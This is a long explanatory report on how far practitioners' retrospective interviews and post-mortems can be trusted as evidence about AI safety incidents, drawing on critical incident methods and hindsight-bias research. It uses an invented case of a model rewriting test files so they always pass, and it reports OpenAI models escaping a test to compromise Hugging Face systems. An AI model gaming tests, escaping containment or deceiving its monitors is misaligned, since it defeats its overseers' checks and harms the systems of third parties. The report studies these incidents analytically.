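# How far practitioners' retrospective accounts can be trusted as evidence about AI safety incidents

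## What a retrospective account is and what it is asked to prove

People outside the organisation that built an artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely see it fail. They learn most of what they know about the causes later, from people who were there. A retrospective account is a description of an incident and its causes by someone who already knows the outcome. These accounts come from practitioners, people who build, train, test, deploy or operate AI systems and who took part in the events they describe. Researchers, regulators and other developers rely on these accounts to decide what went wrong and what to change.

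Aviation relies less on practitioners' retrospective accounts, because specialist teams investigate air accidents and bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board keep a detailed public record of the findings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI has no such system. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue modelled on the aviation ones, draws mainly on news and trade media, which seldom give enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The paper mentions one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their reports on it, and a later study identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public material. For most AI failures nobody publishes such reports, so practitioners' accounts may be the only description of the cause.

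### Some machine-learning terms

A *training run* is the process, often weeks long, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until the model does better at its tasks. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the *reward signal*, stands in for what the developers want, but a model can score well without doing what they want. Models become better at finding shortcuts to high reward as they become more capable, according to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

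A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one moment in the training run. In a *rerun*, engineers train again from a checkpoint with one factor changed, to test whether that factor mattered. An *evaluation* is a test of the model under controlled conditions, and it gives indirect evidence. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it manages severe risks, that its evaluations before release measure "proxies" for the risk. *Deployment* is the release of a model for real use by the public or by the developer's own staff.

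A *log* is an automatic record of the inputs a system received, its outputs, the commands it ran and the scores it got, with the time of each. Logs are one kind of contemporaneous record, meaning any log, message or note made before people knew the outcome. Logs do not capture everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

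### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm has to occur. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the OECD's full list of harms: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database also accepts a "near harm event". Under California's law on frontier AI, as Sidhu and colleagues note, if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count as a critical safety incident before anyone suffers harm, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

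A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats near misses as a valuable source of learning, as civil aviation has long done. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

How an organisation defines an incident can determine whether anyone writes an account of it. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran a conventional security response and disclosed the breach. It responded differently to another episode, in which its models had been active on a wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that this episode looked to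 the company like a research finding. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from its developers' intentions, "largely as a research question".

In this report, an AI safety incident is an event in training, evaluation or deployment in which an AI system's own behaviour caused harm or could have done so. This includes near misses and training runs in which a model learns to cheat or to evade its developers' controls, even if staff catch the problem before release. An outsider's attack on an AI system is a security incident, and counts as a safety incident only if the system's own behaviour was part of what went wrong.

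### Four kinds of account

In a research interview, a researcher questions a practitioner, often months or years after the event, and writes up the answers for other researchers. The researcher chooses the questions and which answers to quote. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), the interviewers prepared a semi-structured protocol, with set topics and room for follow-up questions, and first tested it on three developers. When they asked about "AI safety", participants consistently took the term to mean concrete engineering faults such as privacy leaks, bias, unreliable output and hallucinations (false model output presented as fact). Where necessary, the interviewers steered the conversation further toward such faults.

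Surveys with open questions also collect retrospective accounts, but less detailed ones. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) asked practitioners which problems they had met in running systems and what had caused them. Model performance was the largest theme, at 38%. Respondents attributed various problems to scarce memory, misconfigured cloud infrastructure and faulty updates, among other causes. The study words its main finding as what practitioners reported, and these causes are likewise practitioners' reports.

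An internal post-mortem is a review that an organisation writes for its own staff after it has an incident. The team that ran the system, or a dedicated response team, usually writes it within days or weeks, while the details are fresh and some repairs may still be unfinished. OpenAI says its response teams determine "the root cause, scope, and impact" of an incident, and that the company may then hold a retrospective to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks. The readers are colleagues and managers who want to prevent a repeat, and outsiders seldom see it.

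The published post-mortem comes from the same organisation but addresses customers, researchers, the press and the public. It may follow the event by weeks or many months. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach came out in late August 2026, over a month after the first disclosure. In September, OpenAI set up a standing procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published together with six reports on earlier behaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

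OpenAI said it published because decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the procedure a step in the right direction, but noted that it remains internal and voluntary. Public explanations of any sort are uncommon. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one.

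Staff of the developer or deployer also write reports to regulators, who may act on them, and often write them early. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, so a first report may precede any real investigation. To allow for this, the European Commission's template has reporters give only the "likely cause" at first and definitive causes in the final report, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. On the OECD's proposed form, reporters would give more at the outset, including whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Reporting systems also vary in who submits reports, who receives them, whether near misses qualify and whether reporters can stay anonymous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists these among the choices a designer has to make.

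### Four kinds of claim

Whatever its form, an account can contain four kinds of claim:

- what happened, and when;
- what the people involved knew and intended at the time;
- what caused the failure;
- what would have prevented it.

Few accounts give all four equal room. OpenAI presented its Hugging Face report as a reconstruction of the models' activity, an explanation of why the safeguards failed and a description of how the company was preventing a recurrence, which covers events, cause and prevention. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contained essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning, so a reader could learn little about what people had been thinking. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report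 on the same events.

A witness is also better placed to make some of these claims than others, as an invented case shows. A company is training a model to write code, and the reward is the share of automatic tests that the code passes. On 7 March an infrastructure team updates the model's software environment and accidentally lets the model edit the test files. On 9 March the training team doubles the share of hard problems. On 11 March the reward climbs steeply, and the training team takes this for progress. On 20 March somebody reads the model's output and finds that the model has been rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

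A month later a researcher interviews the engineer who ran the training. She gives the dates correctly. She says that nobody on her team suspected cheating before 20 March, and that they had added hard problems to make the model more capable. The team's messages from that time confirm both statements. She also says, wrongly, that the hard problems drove the model to cheat and that keeping the old mixture would have prevented it. Colleagues retrain from the 8 March checkpoint several times with the old mixture, and the model still rewrites the tests. When they retrain with the hard problems but lock the test files, it never does.

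The engineer is honest, has a good memory, was present for the events and knew her team's intentions. But she had never seen the run with the old mixture, because none existed until her colleagues made one. Claims about cause and prevention both depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a witness to the events could not have seen. She made a sensible inference from timing instead, since her team's change came two days before the jump in reward and she had not heard about the other team's update.

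### Causes, contributing factors and the "root cause"

A causal claim states that the incident would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without some factor. This is the counterfactual test. In symbols, a factor F was a cause of an incident I if

P(I | F present) > P(I | F absent),

where P is the probability of the incident and everything else about the situation stays the same. The last condition is the hard one to meet. It would not be enough to show that cheating is commoner in training runs with many hard problems, since those runs may differ from others in a dozen further ways.

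Claims about real models have the same form. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind concluded that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining (the first, general stage of training on large amounts of data) combined with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This implies that the properties would largely remain without reinforcement learning. The researchers called the result surprising, and they work for the company that built the models.

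The test is known to fail when two factors were each sufficient to cause the incident. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes. The answer also depends on how the incident is described. Locking the test files stops the model from rewriting tests, but a model with the same reward signal may find another way to score without solving the problem, so the lock may do little to prevent similar incidents.

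An incident usually depends on more than one factor. In the invented case, the model could not have rewritten the tests without access to the files, and it would have gained nothing by doing so if the reward had depended on something besides passed tests. The cheating would have ended before 20 March if somebody had read the output on the 12th. Each of these is a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts such factors into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools available to the model, and the model's own "cognitive errors", such as misreading a request. The cognitive errors come last in the sequence and arise from the other two kinds of factor.

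Naming a single "root cause" gives one contributing factor priority over the others, and many safety researchers reject the practice. Practitioners do not always name a single cause either. When the reporters Fried and Sabin asked Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, about the incidents of 2026, Chen named both weak internal controls and models that had improved faster than expected, and said, "I think it's a combination". One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" to show how firm the judgement is.

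### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge a measurement by its reliability and validity. Reliability is whether repeated or independent measurements give the same answer, and validity is whether that answer is true of what is being measured. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid.

*From Incidents to Insights* describes how two coauthors sorted the victims of AI incidents into groups and checked each other's labels for consistency. This tested reliability. It showed that the two applied the categories in much the same way, but it could not show that the news reports behind the labels were correct.

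The same holds for agreement among witnesses. Suppose that five members of the training team in the invented case all blame the hard problems. They watched the same reward curve, sat in the same meeting on 20 March and perhaps read the same draft of the post-mortem, and none of them knew about the update of 7 March. Their agreement shows that this team answers the question consistently. Whether it is also evidence that the answer is true depends on how they reached it. Disagreement is more informative in one respect, because if two witnesses give incompatible causes, at least one must be wrong.

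### Four views of such accounts

Defenders of careful interviewing hold that practitioners know things that logs don't record, and that a skilled interviewer can get good evidence of what went wrong by keeping them to one specific event. Psychologists who study judgement object that knowing the outcome changes what people remember expecting and how harshly they judge the decisions that led to it. Other critics argue that people and companies tend to remember and publish the version that favours them. Many safety scientists value retrospective accounts as evidence of how the work looked to the people doing it, but deny that such accounts can reveal a single cause.

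## The view that well-conducted interviews give good evidence

Defenders of retrospective interviews trust only those that follow particular procedures, two of which have the longest record. In the critical incident technique, which the American psychologist John Flanagan developed during the Second World War, researchers collect many short accounts of events that helped or harmed an activity and sort them into categories. This would suit a researcher who wanted to know how engineers across the industry miss cheating by their models. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues built on Flanagan's work in the 1980s, an interviewer goes through a single demanding event several times with set questions. A researcher could use it to understand why one training run failed.

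### Flanagan's pilots

Flanagan worked in the Aviation Psychology Program of the US Army Air Forces, which aimed to improve flight training, bombing effectiveness and combat leadership. He asked trainees and veterans to describe exactly what they had done, successfully and unsuccessfully, in a given activity (Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann, *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*). In one question, which Woolsey quotes in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1986), he asked pilots to think of a time in combat flying when they had felt disoriented or had strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt that brought on the experience".

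That wording requires two kinds of claim from a pilot. He can report what he saw before the vertigo began, but he has to infer that the sight caused it. This mattered little for Flanagan's purpose, which was to list what a pilot must be able to do. According to Woolsey, the lists served selection and training better than the vague descriptions the services had used before.

After the war Flanagan turned the procedure into a general method and published it as *The critical incident technique* (1954). It has five steps. Applied to engineers who watch over training runs, they would go roughly like this:

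1. State the aim of the activity in plain words, for example "to notice when a model earns reward without doing the task". Woolsey found this one of the harder steps. In a study of grief counselling that she cites, experts could not agree whether the aim was "recovery" or "progress".
2. Decide who will report, on which events, and what makes an event relevant to the aim.
3. Collect the incidents, usually by interview, until they become repetitive. Flanagan thought this could take as few as 100 incidents or as many as 4,000. By one rule of thumb, researchers can stop when another hundred incidents add only two or three new behaviours.
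4. Sort the incidents into categories. Flanagan offered no formula for this and wrote that it takes "insight, experience, and judgment".
5. Report the categories at a level of detail that suits the people who will use them.

### Which incidents to accept

The method's rigour comes mostly from its rules for which accounts to accept. The event must have happened, somebody must have observed it directly, and it must have had a marked effect on the outcome. Flanagan preferred factual reports of behaviour to ratings and opinions based on general impressions. These rules would therefore exclude "Our monitoring was poor" but allow "On 12 March I saw that the tests were finishing in half the usual time, and I did not open the output."

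Later users of the critical incident technique have tightened its rules. Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*, count a factor only if the participant can give an example of it and say why it mattered. In one of their examples, a participant says only that supportive colleagues helped. The researcher must ask about this again in a second interview, and drops it if the participant cannot add an example or explain its importance.

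Flanagan also wanted reports to be recent, but Woolsey relaxed this requirement in her study of close friendships. She had planned to accept only incidents from the past year, but in trial interviews people described much older ones clearly and in detail because those incidents meant so much to them. She thinks recency matters far more when people report on others or on events less important to them.

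The most important rule is that a researcher can take an account of an incident as accurate if its details are full and precise. If the account is vague, Flanagan held, some of it may be wrong. The rule is sensible because somebody who remembers an episode can usually say what was on the screen and who else was in the room, while somebody with only a general impression tends to speak in general terms. An interviewer can also apply the rule on the spot, without any other record.

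But detail is a sign of accuracy only to the extent that inaccurate accounts are vaguer. A mistaken account can also become detailed, for example because the practitioner has told the story many times or reread the team's messages the evening before the interview. The engineer in the invented case would easily pass Flanagan's test because her dates were exact, but her explanation of the cheating was still wrong.

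### Klein's fire officers

Klein's group adopted Flanagan's approach to study how fire officers make decisions in seconds with lives at stake. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers who had 23 years' experience on average. The officers described 32 incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 points where somebody could have acted differently. There was any sign that the officer had compared two or more options in under 12% of these. In over 80%, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what usually works.

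This result is a good argument for the method because the interviewers had pushed for the opposite answer. They knew that officers might say what the interviewers seemed to want to hear, so they first asked for an account of deliberate comparison and calculation, and tried other descriptions only when they could not get one. They had also expected to hear about decisions the officers found difficult, but rarely did. An officer who merely wanted to please would have described weighing the options. Some officers may still have weighed options briefly and forgotten it. The researchers also had to infer a good deal. Officers often could not name any alternative to what they had done, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one.

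In one of the incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and was oddly quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". From the interview, Klein and colleagues inferred instead that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and that the mismatch had alarmed him.

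The officer reported what he had observed, the researchers explained his decision, and the collapse of the floor revealed where the fire was. Without the interview, nobody would have known that the quiet mattered.

Klein and colleagues made only modest claims for their evidence. They argued that people report non-routine events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones, and that fire chiefs described their most challenging incidents vividly even after five or ten years. Of the 32 incidents, 13 were more than a year old. They considered introspection a legitimate source of data "with its own peculiar biases and limitations", and valued it mainly as a source of hypotheses. A vivid account can still be wrong, so vividness supports their argument less than they suggested.

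### How the critical decision method works

In 2006 Beth Crandall, Klein and Robert Hoffman described the interview in four phases, which most users now follow. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, call the phases "sweeps" because the interviewer goes over the same event in each one, looking for something different.

The first step is to choose an event in which the practitioner personally made decisions that affected the outcome. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, looked for incidents from the previous three months or so in which a less experienced person might have failed. They welcomed errors, which they found to be good sources of data on how people use what they know. The practitioner then tells the story from start to finish with as few interruptions as possible. Klein's group found that this led practitioners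 to see the interviewer as a listener, whereas early questions might have felt like an interrogation.

Next the interviewer builds a timeline. Brown and colleagues recommend telling the story back to the practitioner, warning that the notes probably contain mistakes and asking for corrections. The interviewer and practitioner then mark the turning points. In one study, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick the scenes it would need. People jump between events when they tell a story, so the timeline puts them in order. It also shows what information was available at each decision. Building it takes the practitioner back through the event from another angle, a technique that Klein's group borrowed from research on eyewitnesses.

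In the third sweep, "deepening", the interviewer stops at each turning point and asks about cues, goals, expectations, similar past cases and other possible actions. Surfing Complexity's *Why you can't just ask "why"*, a blog post on software incidents, warns against asking engineers to explain their actions, because people make up reasons without knowing it. It is safer to ask where they looked first and what they saw there. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a short form of the interview with similarly plain questions, such as what information the person used and where it came from.

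The last sweep consists of "what if" questions. In an intensive care study that Brown and colleagues describe, interviewers asked hospital consultants how a novice might have behaved, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone in the same position.

Suppose the engineer in the invented case noticed on 12 March, the day after the reward jumped, that the automatic tests were finishing in half the usual time. She let the run continue. An interviewer might ask her the following.

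| Sweep | Questions for the engineer | What the answers can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the event | "Can you think of a time when you kept a run going although something looked odd?" | One event in which she made the decision |
| Timeline | "I have you noticing the faster tests on the 12th, a day after the reward went up. Is that right?" "Who else was looking at the run that day?" | The order of events, with her corrections |
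| Deepening | "What was on your screen when you noticed?" "What had you expected the test times to do?" "Had you seen tests speed up before, and what had it meant then?" "What else could you have done at that point?" | What she noticed, expected and considered |
| "What if" | "What would somebody new to the team have made of it?" "If the reward had stayed flat, would you have opened the output?" | What made her confident enough to go on |

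She might answer that tests had sped up once before, after a hardware upgrade, and that she assumed the same thing had happened again. A log would show the test times, but probably not that she had looked at them, let alone that she had a harmless explanation for them. A manager who reads only the log may conclude that she was careless and tell everybody to be more careful. From the interview, the manager would learn that the team had no quick way to tell a faster machine from a broken test.

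Defenders can give many examples of such knowledge. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, no pilot would take off until after lunch, a rule that no official procedure would contain. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes the method's use with programmers who are expert at debugging complex systems, which is work close to AI development.

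"What if" questions need more caution, because the answers can be mistaken for a counterfactual test of what caused an incident. Klein and MacGregor asked firefighters what might have happened if they had not taken some action, and found the answers useful because they showed what the firefighters had expected and why they had acted. An engineer who says that the old mixture of problems would have prevented the cheating likewise gives good evidence of what she believes about the model, but only a rerun can show what the model would have done.

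### The reliability evidence

Researchers have checked in several ways whether these methods give stable results. Woolsey and Butterfield et al. both cite a study by Andersson and Nilsson (1964) on the reliability and validity of Flanagan's technique. In her own research on friendship, Woolsey planned to interview 40 women and 40 men but stopped after 35 of each because the incidents had clearly begun to repeat. She also had three research assistants independently pick out the incidents from the same interview. She corrected their choices against her own and repeated the exercise until all three consistently found the same incidents.

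When incidents start to repeat, a researcher can be fairly confident that the list of categories is nearly complete. The agreement among the assistants is weaker evidence, since they had learned to match Woolsey's choices. Neither result shows whether the individual stories are accurate. A mistake that practitioners share, such as a training team's belief that hard problems caused the cheating, would appear in many interviews and look like a well-established category.

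Taynor, Crandall and Wiggins carried out a retest study of the critical decision method in 1987, which Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt discussed in their 1998 review of the method. A retest checks whether a person interviewed again about the same event after an interval gives the same account. An account that changed from month to month would be of little use as evidence. But even perfect agreement could mean either that the person remembers the event well or that they remember the first interview well. An interview that builds a clear timeline and has the practitioner confirm it gives them a tidy story to repeat.

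Other studies measure whether researchers agree on how to label what practitioners say. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents*, Plant and Stanton interviewed 20 helicopter pilots with the critical decision method, divided the transcripts into segments of a sentence or less, and labelled each segment as prior knowledge, action or information from the outside world. In earlier work with these three labels, different coders had agreed on 86% of segments, and coders had agreed with their own earlier labels 83% of the time over four weeks. Two people who labelled at random, using each label equally often, would agree about a third of the time. Plant and Stanton then divided the labels into 33 finer ones. Three coders applied these to 216 segments and matched the lead author's choices 80% to 85% of the time.

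The fire study had no such check, because coding took between three and seven hours per incident and Klein and colleagues decided that a formal test of agreement was not feasible. Team members read and criticised one another's work instead. Two officers of different rank also described the same fire. Comparing their accounts could have been a small test of whether two witnesses agree, but the team entered them as separate incidents offering different perspectives. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US government's healthcare research agency, still lists questionable reliability among the technique's disadvantages. It adds that operators may be reluctant to take part when others may scrutinise their performance.

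Butterfield and colleagues responded to doubts of this sort with nine "credibility checks" in their enhanced version of Flanagan's technique, which also adds some new questions. Two of these checks are whether the interviewers kept to the method (interview fidelity) and whether new interviews have stopped producing new categories (exhaustiveness). The researchers also calculate how many of the participants contributed to each category (participation rates), and they send participants the incidents drawn from their interviews to see whether they recognise them.

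These are useful protections against a careless or overconfident researcher. If an interviewer misunderstood the engineer and wrote that she ignored the faster tests, she could correct it. But she would also approve the sentence about hard problems, because she believes it. Sending an account back to its source tests whether the researcher understood the witness, but it does not correct the witness's own mistakes. The same limit applies to one of the new questions, in which participants draw up a "wish list" of missing things they believe would have helped. Each item is a claim about prevention, and none of the four checks above compares it with what happens when somebody supplies the missing thing.

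### From stable accounts to true causes

Woolsey writes that research has shown the critical incident technique to be "both reliable and valid" for producing a comprehensive and detailed description of a subject area. A description can be comprehensive in that sense if it includes everything practitioners consider important, even if they are wrong about what caused a particular event. To check whether they are right about causes, somebody would have to compare their accounts with an independent record, which none of the reliability tests described above did.

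One of Plant and Stanton's pilots shows the difference. In flight, he received a warning of a fire in one engine. He followed the procedure and discharged an extinguisher into the engine bay. The warning stopped, then came back. The same thing happened with the second extinguisher, and he returned to base and landed. Engineers then examined the aircraft and found that there had been no fire, only an electrical fault in the warning system. Coders could agree on every label in his transcript, and he could tell the same story a year later, but neither would show whether the engine had burned.

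Sometimes the witness is the right person to ask about what caused an incident. Another of the pilots was supposed to check that the engine switches were off before starting, but he started the engine without realising it. When he went on to check the throttle, the engine surged with a loud explosion. There were few steps between cause and effect, and each was either his own action or something well understood about engines. He also thought that he had made the mistake because the crew was too rushed, which is harder to establish because it depends on what he would have done on a calmer day. Explanations of what happened in an AI training run are usually more like his claim about being rushed than his account of the explosion, because thousands of automatic updates separate an engineer's decision from the model's behaviour, and she sees none of them happen.

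The flying programme in which Flanagan began tested its predictions against the facts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Clemans Flanagan*, 1,000 trainees took the programme's full set of selection tests, and the psychologists kept the scores confidential until the project was over. They then compared the scores with how the trainees had performed and found a clear relationship. A comparable test of interviews would collect practitioners' causal claims about a set of AI failures, put them aside, and have another team establish the causes by rerunning the training. The share of correct claims would directly measure the interviews' validity.

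The closest thing to such evidence comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) of 20 studies of instruction based on cognitive task analysis, the family of methods that includes the critical decision method. The effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average learner given such instruction would do better than about 81% of the comparison group. Experts' accounts could hardly have this effect if they were mostly invented. Still, instruction combines what many experts do, and it can work even when they misunderstand why their actions work, as when a recruit learns to leave a hot, quiet house from an officer who believes in a sixth sense.

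Memory is another difficulty in carrying the methods over to AI. Klein's group relied on the finding that people remember non-routine events well, and they could choose incidents that had been dramatic at the time. Someone investigating an AI failure cannot choose the incident. In the invented case, the engineer decided on 12 March, an ordinary day, to do nothing about a number that she thought she could explain. The decision became memorable only on 20 March, when somebody discovered the cheating. Her memory of glancing at test times on 12 March deserves less confidence than Klein placed in fire officers, though her memory of the discovery may deserve as much.

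### What the methods were for

Defenders can fairly reply that much of this criticism faults the methods for not doing something they were never meant to do. Klein and colleagues wrote that they were concerned with how experienced officers decide, and that it did not matter to them whether the decisions were correct. Brown and colleagues hold that researchers who use such methods should study how an expert reached a choice, not whether it was right. They recommend the methods for the early stages of building a theory, not for testing one. On this view, the engineer's interview succeeds if it shows what she noticed, how she interpreted it and what she did.

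The reply is convincing for the critical decision method, though its users do not always keep to it. Burke and Hendry say in *Decision making on the London incident ground* that the method's data cover content, context and process, and they gloss "process" as "why did it happen?". That question falls within the method's proper subject if "it" means the officer's decision, but not if "it" means the incident.

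Flanagan's technique is harder to defend in this way because it relies on causal judgments from the start. An incident is "critical" only if it significantly affected the outcome, and the person telling the story usually decides whether it did. Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues list why an action was effective as one of the standard questions. A researcher who collects critical incidents from AI engineers therefore also collects their causal beliefs, which influence what they choose to report. The training team would not report the infrastructure team's update of 7 March as an incident, since none of them knew about it.

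A careful interview is therefore good evidence mainly of events as the practitioner experienced them and of what they understood at each point. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the model's behaviour, though it can help someone else find the cause. The engineer, for example, mentioned the faster tests only to explain why she had not worried. A colleague reading the transcript might wonder why harder problems would make tests run faster, open the test files, and start the reruns from there.

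## The view that knowing the outcome distorts the account

A practitioner interviewed about an incident already knows how it ended. Psychologists who study judgement argue that this knowledge changes the account, even when the witness is honest and the interviewer careful. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more likely or foreseeable than it seemed before it was known. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event. Outcome bias is a separate tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

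Both biases could affect the engineer in the invented case, who noticed on 12 March that the tests were running faster and let the training continue. Hindsight bias might lead her to believe that the faster tests had obviously pointed to cheating. Outcome bias might lead her to call her decision careless, although she would have called it sensible if the cause had been another hardware upgrade.

### Remembered forecasts of two state visits

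In 1972 the US president, Richard Nixon, visited China and then the Soviet Union. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) describe giving students at two Israeli universities a list of 15 possible outcomes for each trip. One was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once, and another was that the Americans and Soviets would agree on a joint space programme. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0% to 100%, without being told that a second questionnaire would follow.

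Some students received the second questionnaire two weeks later and others after several months. It listed the same outcomes in a different order and asked students to reproduce the probabilities they had given earlier. If they had forgotten a number, they were to give the one they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. They said which events they believed had happened only after they had finished this task.

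For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% erred in the expected direction, towards lower numbers, which is not clearly above chance. On the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a forecast of 20% was remembered as about 61% if the student thought the event had occurred, and as about 20% if not. Few unlikely events happened, so the 61% rests on relatively few answers.

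The bias also seemed to grow with time. For events that students believed had happened, 67% showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two sets of students came mostly from different classes. If the bias does grow with time, that matters for AI incidents, because a company may write its post-mortem within days while a researcher may be interviewed a year later.

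Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecasts and had to reconstruct what they would have said. These students erred in much the same way as those who had made forecasts, so forecasting beforehand gave little protection against the distortion. An engineer who estimated a risk before a training run may therefore describe her earlier view no more accurately than a colleague who made no estimate, unless she checks a written record.

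Fischhoff and Beyth worried most about what people would fail to learn. Of the events to which students had given a 5% chance, 16% happened, so the trips held some surprises, but hardly any outcomes were surprising given the forecasts the students remembered making. Somebody who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% may decide to prepare for 50% risks in future, and will again be unprepared when the next 30% risk comes true.

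### One war with four endings

Students in the Nixon study had followed the news for weeks, so Fischhoff turned to obscure historical events to control exactly what people knew. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, reports three experiments. In the first, people read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only this passage. The other four groups each read an added sentence giving a different result: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Three of these groups therefore read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four results had been.

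English-speaking students gave a British victory a 34% chance on average if they had read no ending, and 57% if they had read that the British won. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which produced 24 comparisons in all. In every comparison, people thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened. Reading this raised their estimates by an average of 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds. The odds increased by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed less likely to people who read no ending.

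The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of readers rated this fact 5.78 on average if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 if they had read no ending. This effect may damage an incident review more than the shift in probabilities does, because reviewers choose contributing factors from the facts that seem relevant. In the invented case, the faster tests were one number among many on 12 March and became an obvious warning sign only after somebody had found the cheating.

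In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher than people who did not know them. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who had not read the outcome, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. A manager who reviews an engineer's decision has to make this kind of guess about what the engineer could see.

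Fischhoff favors the explanation that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, so easily that they don't notice. He also suggests that they reason backwards from the outcome, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and may never see where a person starting at the entrance could get lost.

### Which of an account's claims suffer

Later researchers divided hindsight bias into three parts: a changed memory of one's own earlier judgement, an impression that the outcome was inevitable, and an impression that it was foreseeable. According to *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, each can occur without the others. The three parts affect different claims in a retrospective account.

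Changes in memory make claims about what people knew and intended at the time less reliable. Suppose that on 12 March the engineer had said there was a 5% chance that the model was cheating. By late April she might sincerely remember having been uneasy. A reader of the interview would then conclude that the team had suspected a problem and carried on regardless, when the engineer had a reasonable explanation for what she saw.

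The impression that an incident was inevitable makes causal claims less reliable, because those claims depend on comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. If the training team thinks that hard problems were bound to make the model cheat, it has no reason to ask whether the cheating also required something else, such as access to the test files. Staff may also overlook real causes in their own work if they conclude that a model this capable would have found some way to cheat whatever they did.

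The impression that an incident was foreseeable distorts claims about prevention most. If it seems that anybody could have seen the cheating coming, a review may recommend that staff be more alert, but this will work only if staff could have recognized the warning at the time. A practitioner who overestimates how clear the warning was will also overestimate how much alertness would have helped.

Claims about what happened and when are safer, because the experiments measured judgements of probability and relevance, not memory for dates or the order of events. Knowing the outcome may still affect which events a practitioner mentions.

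### How large and how secure the effect is

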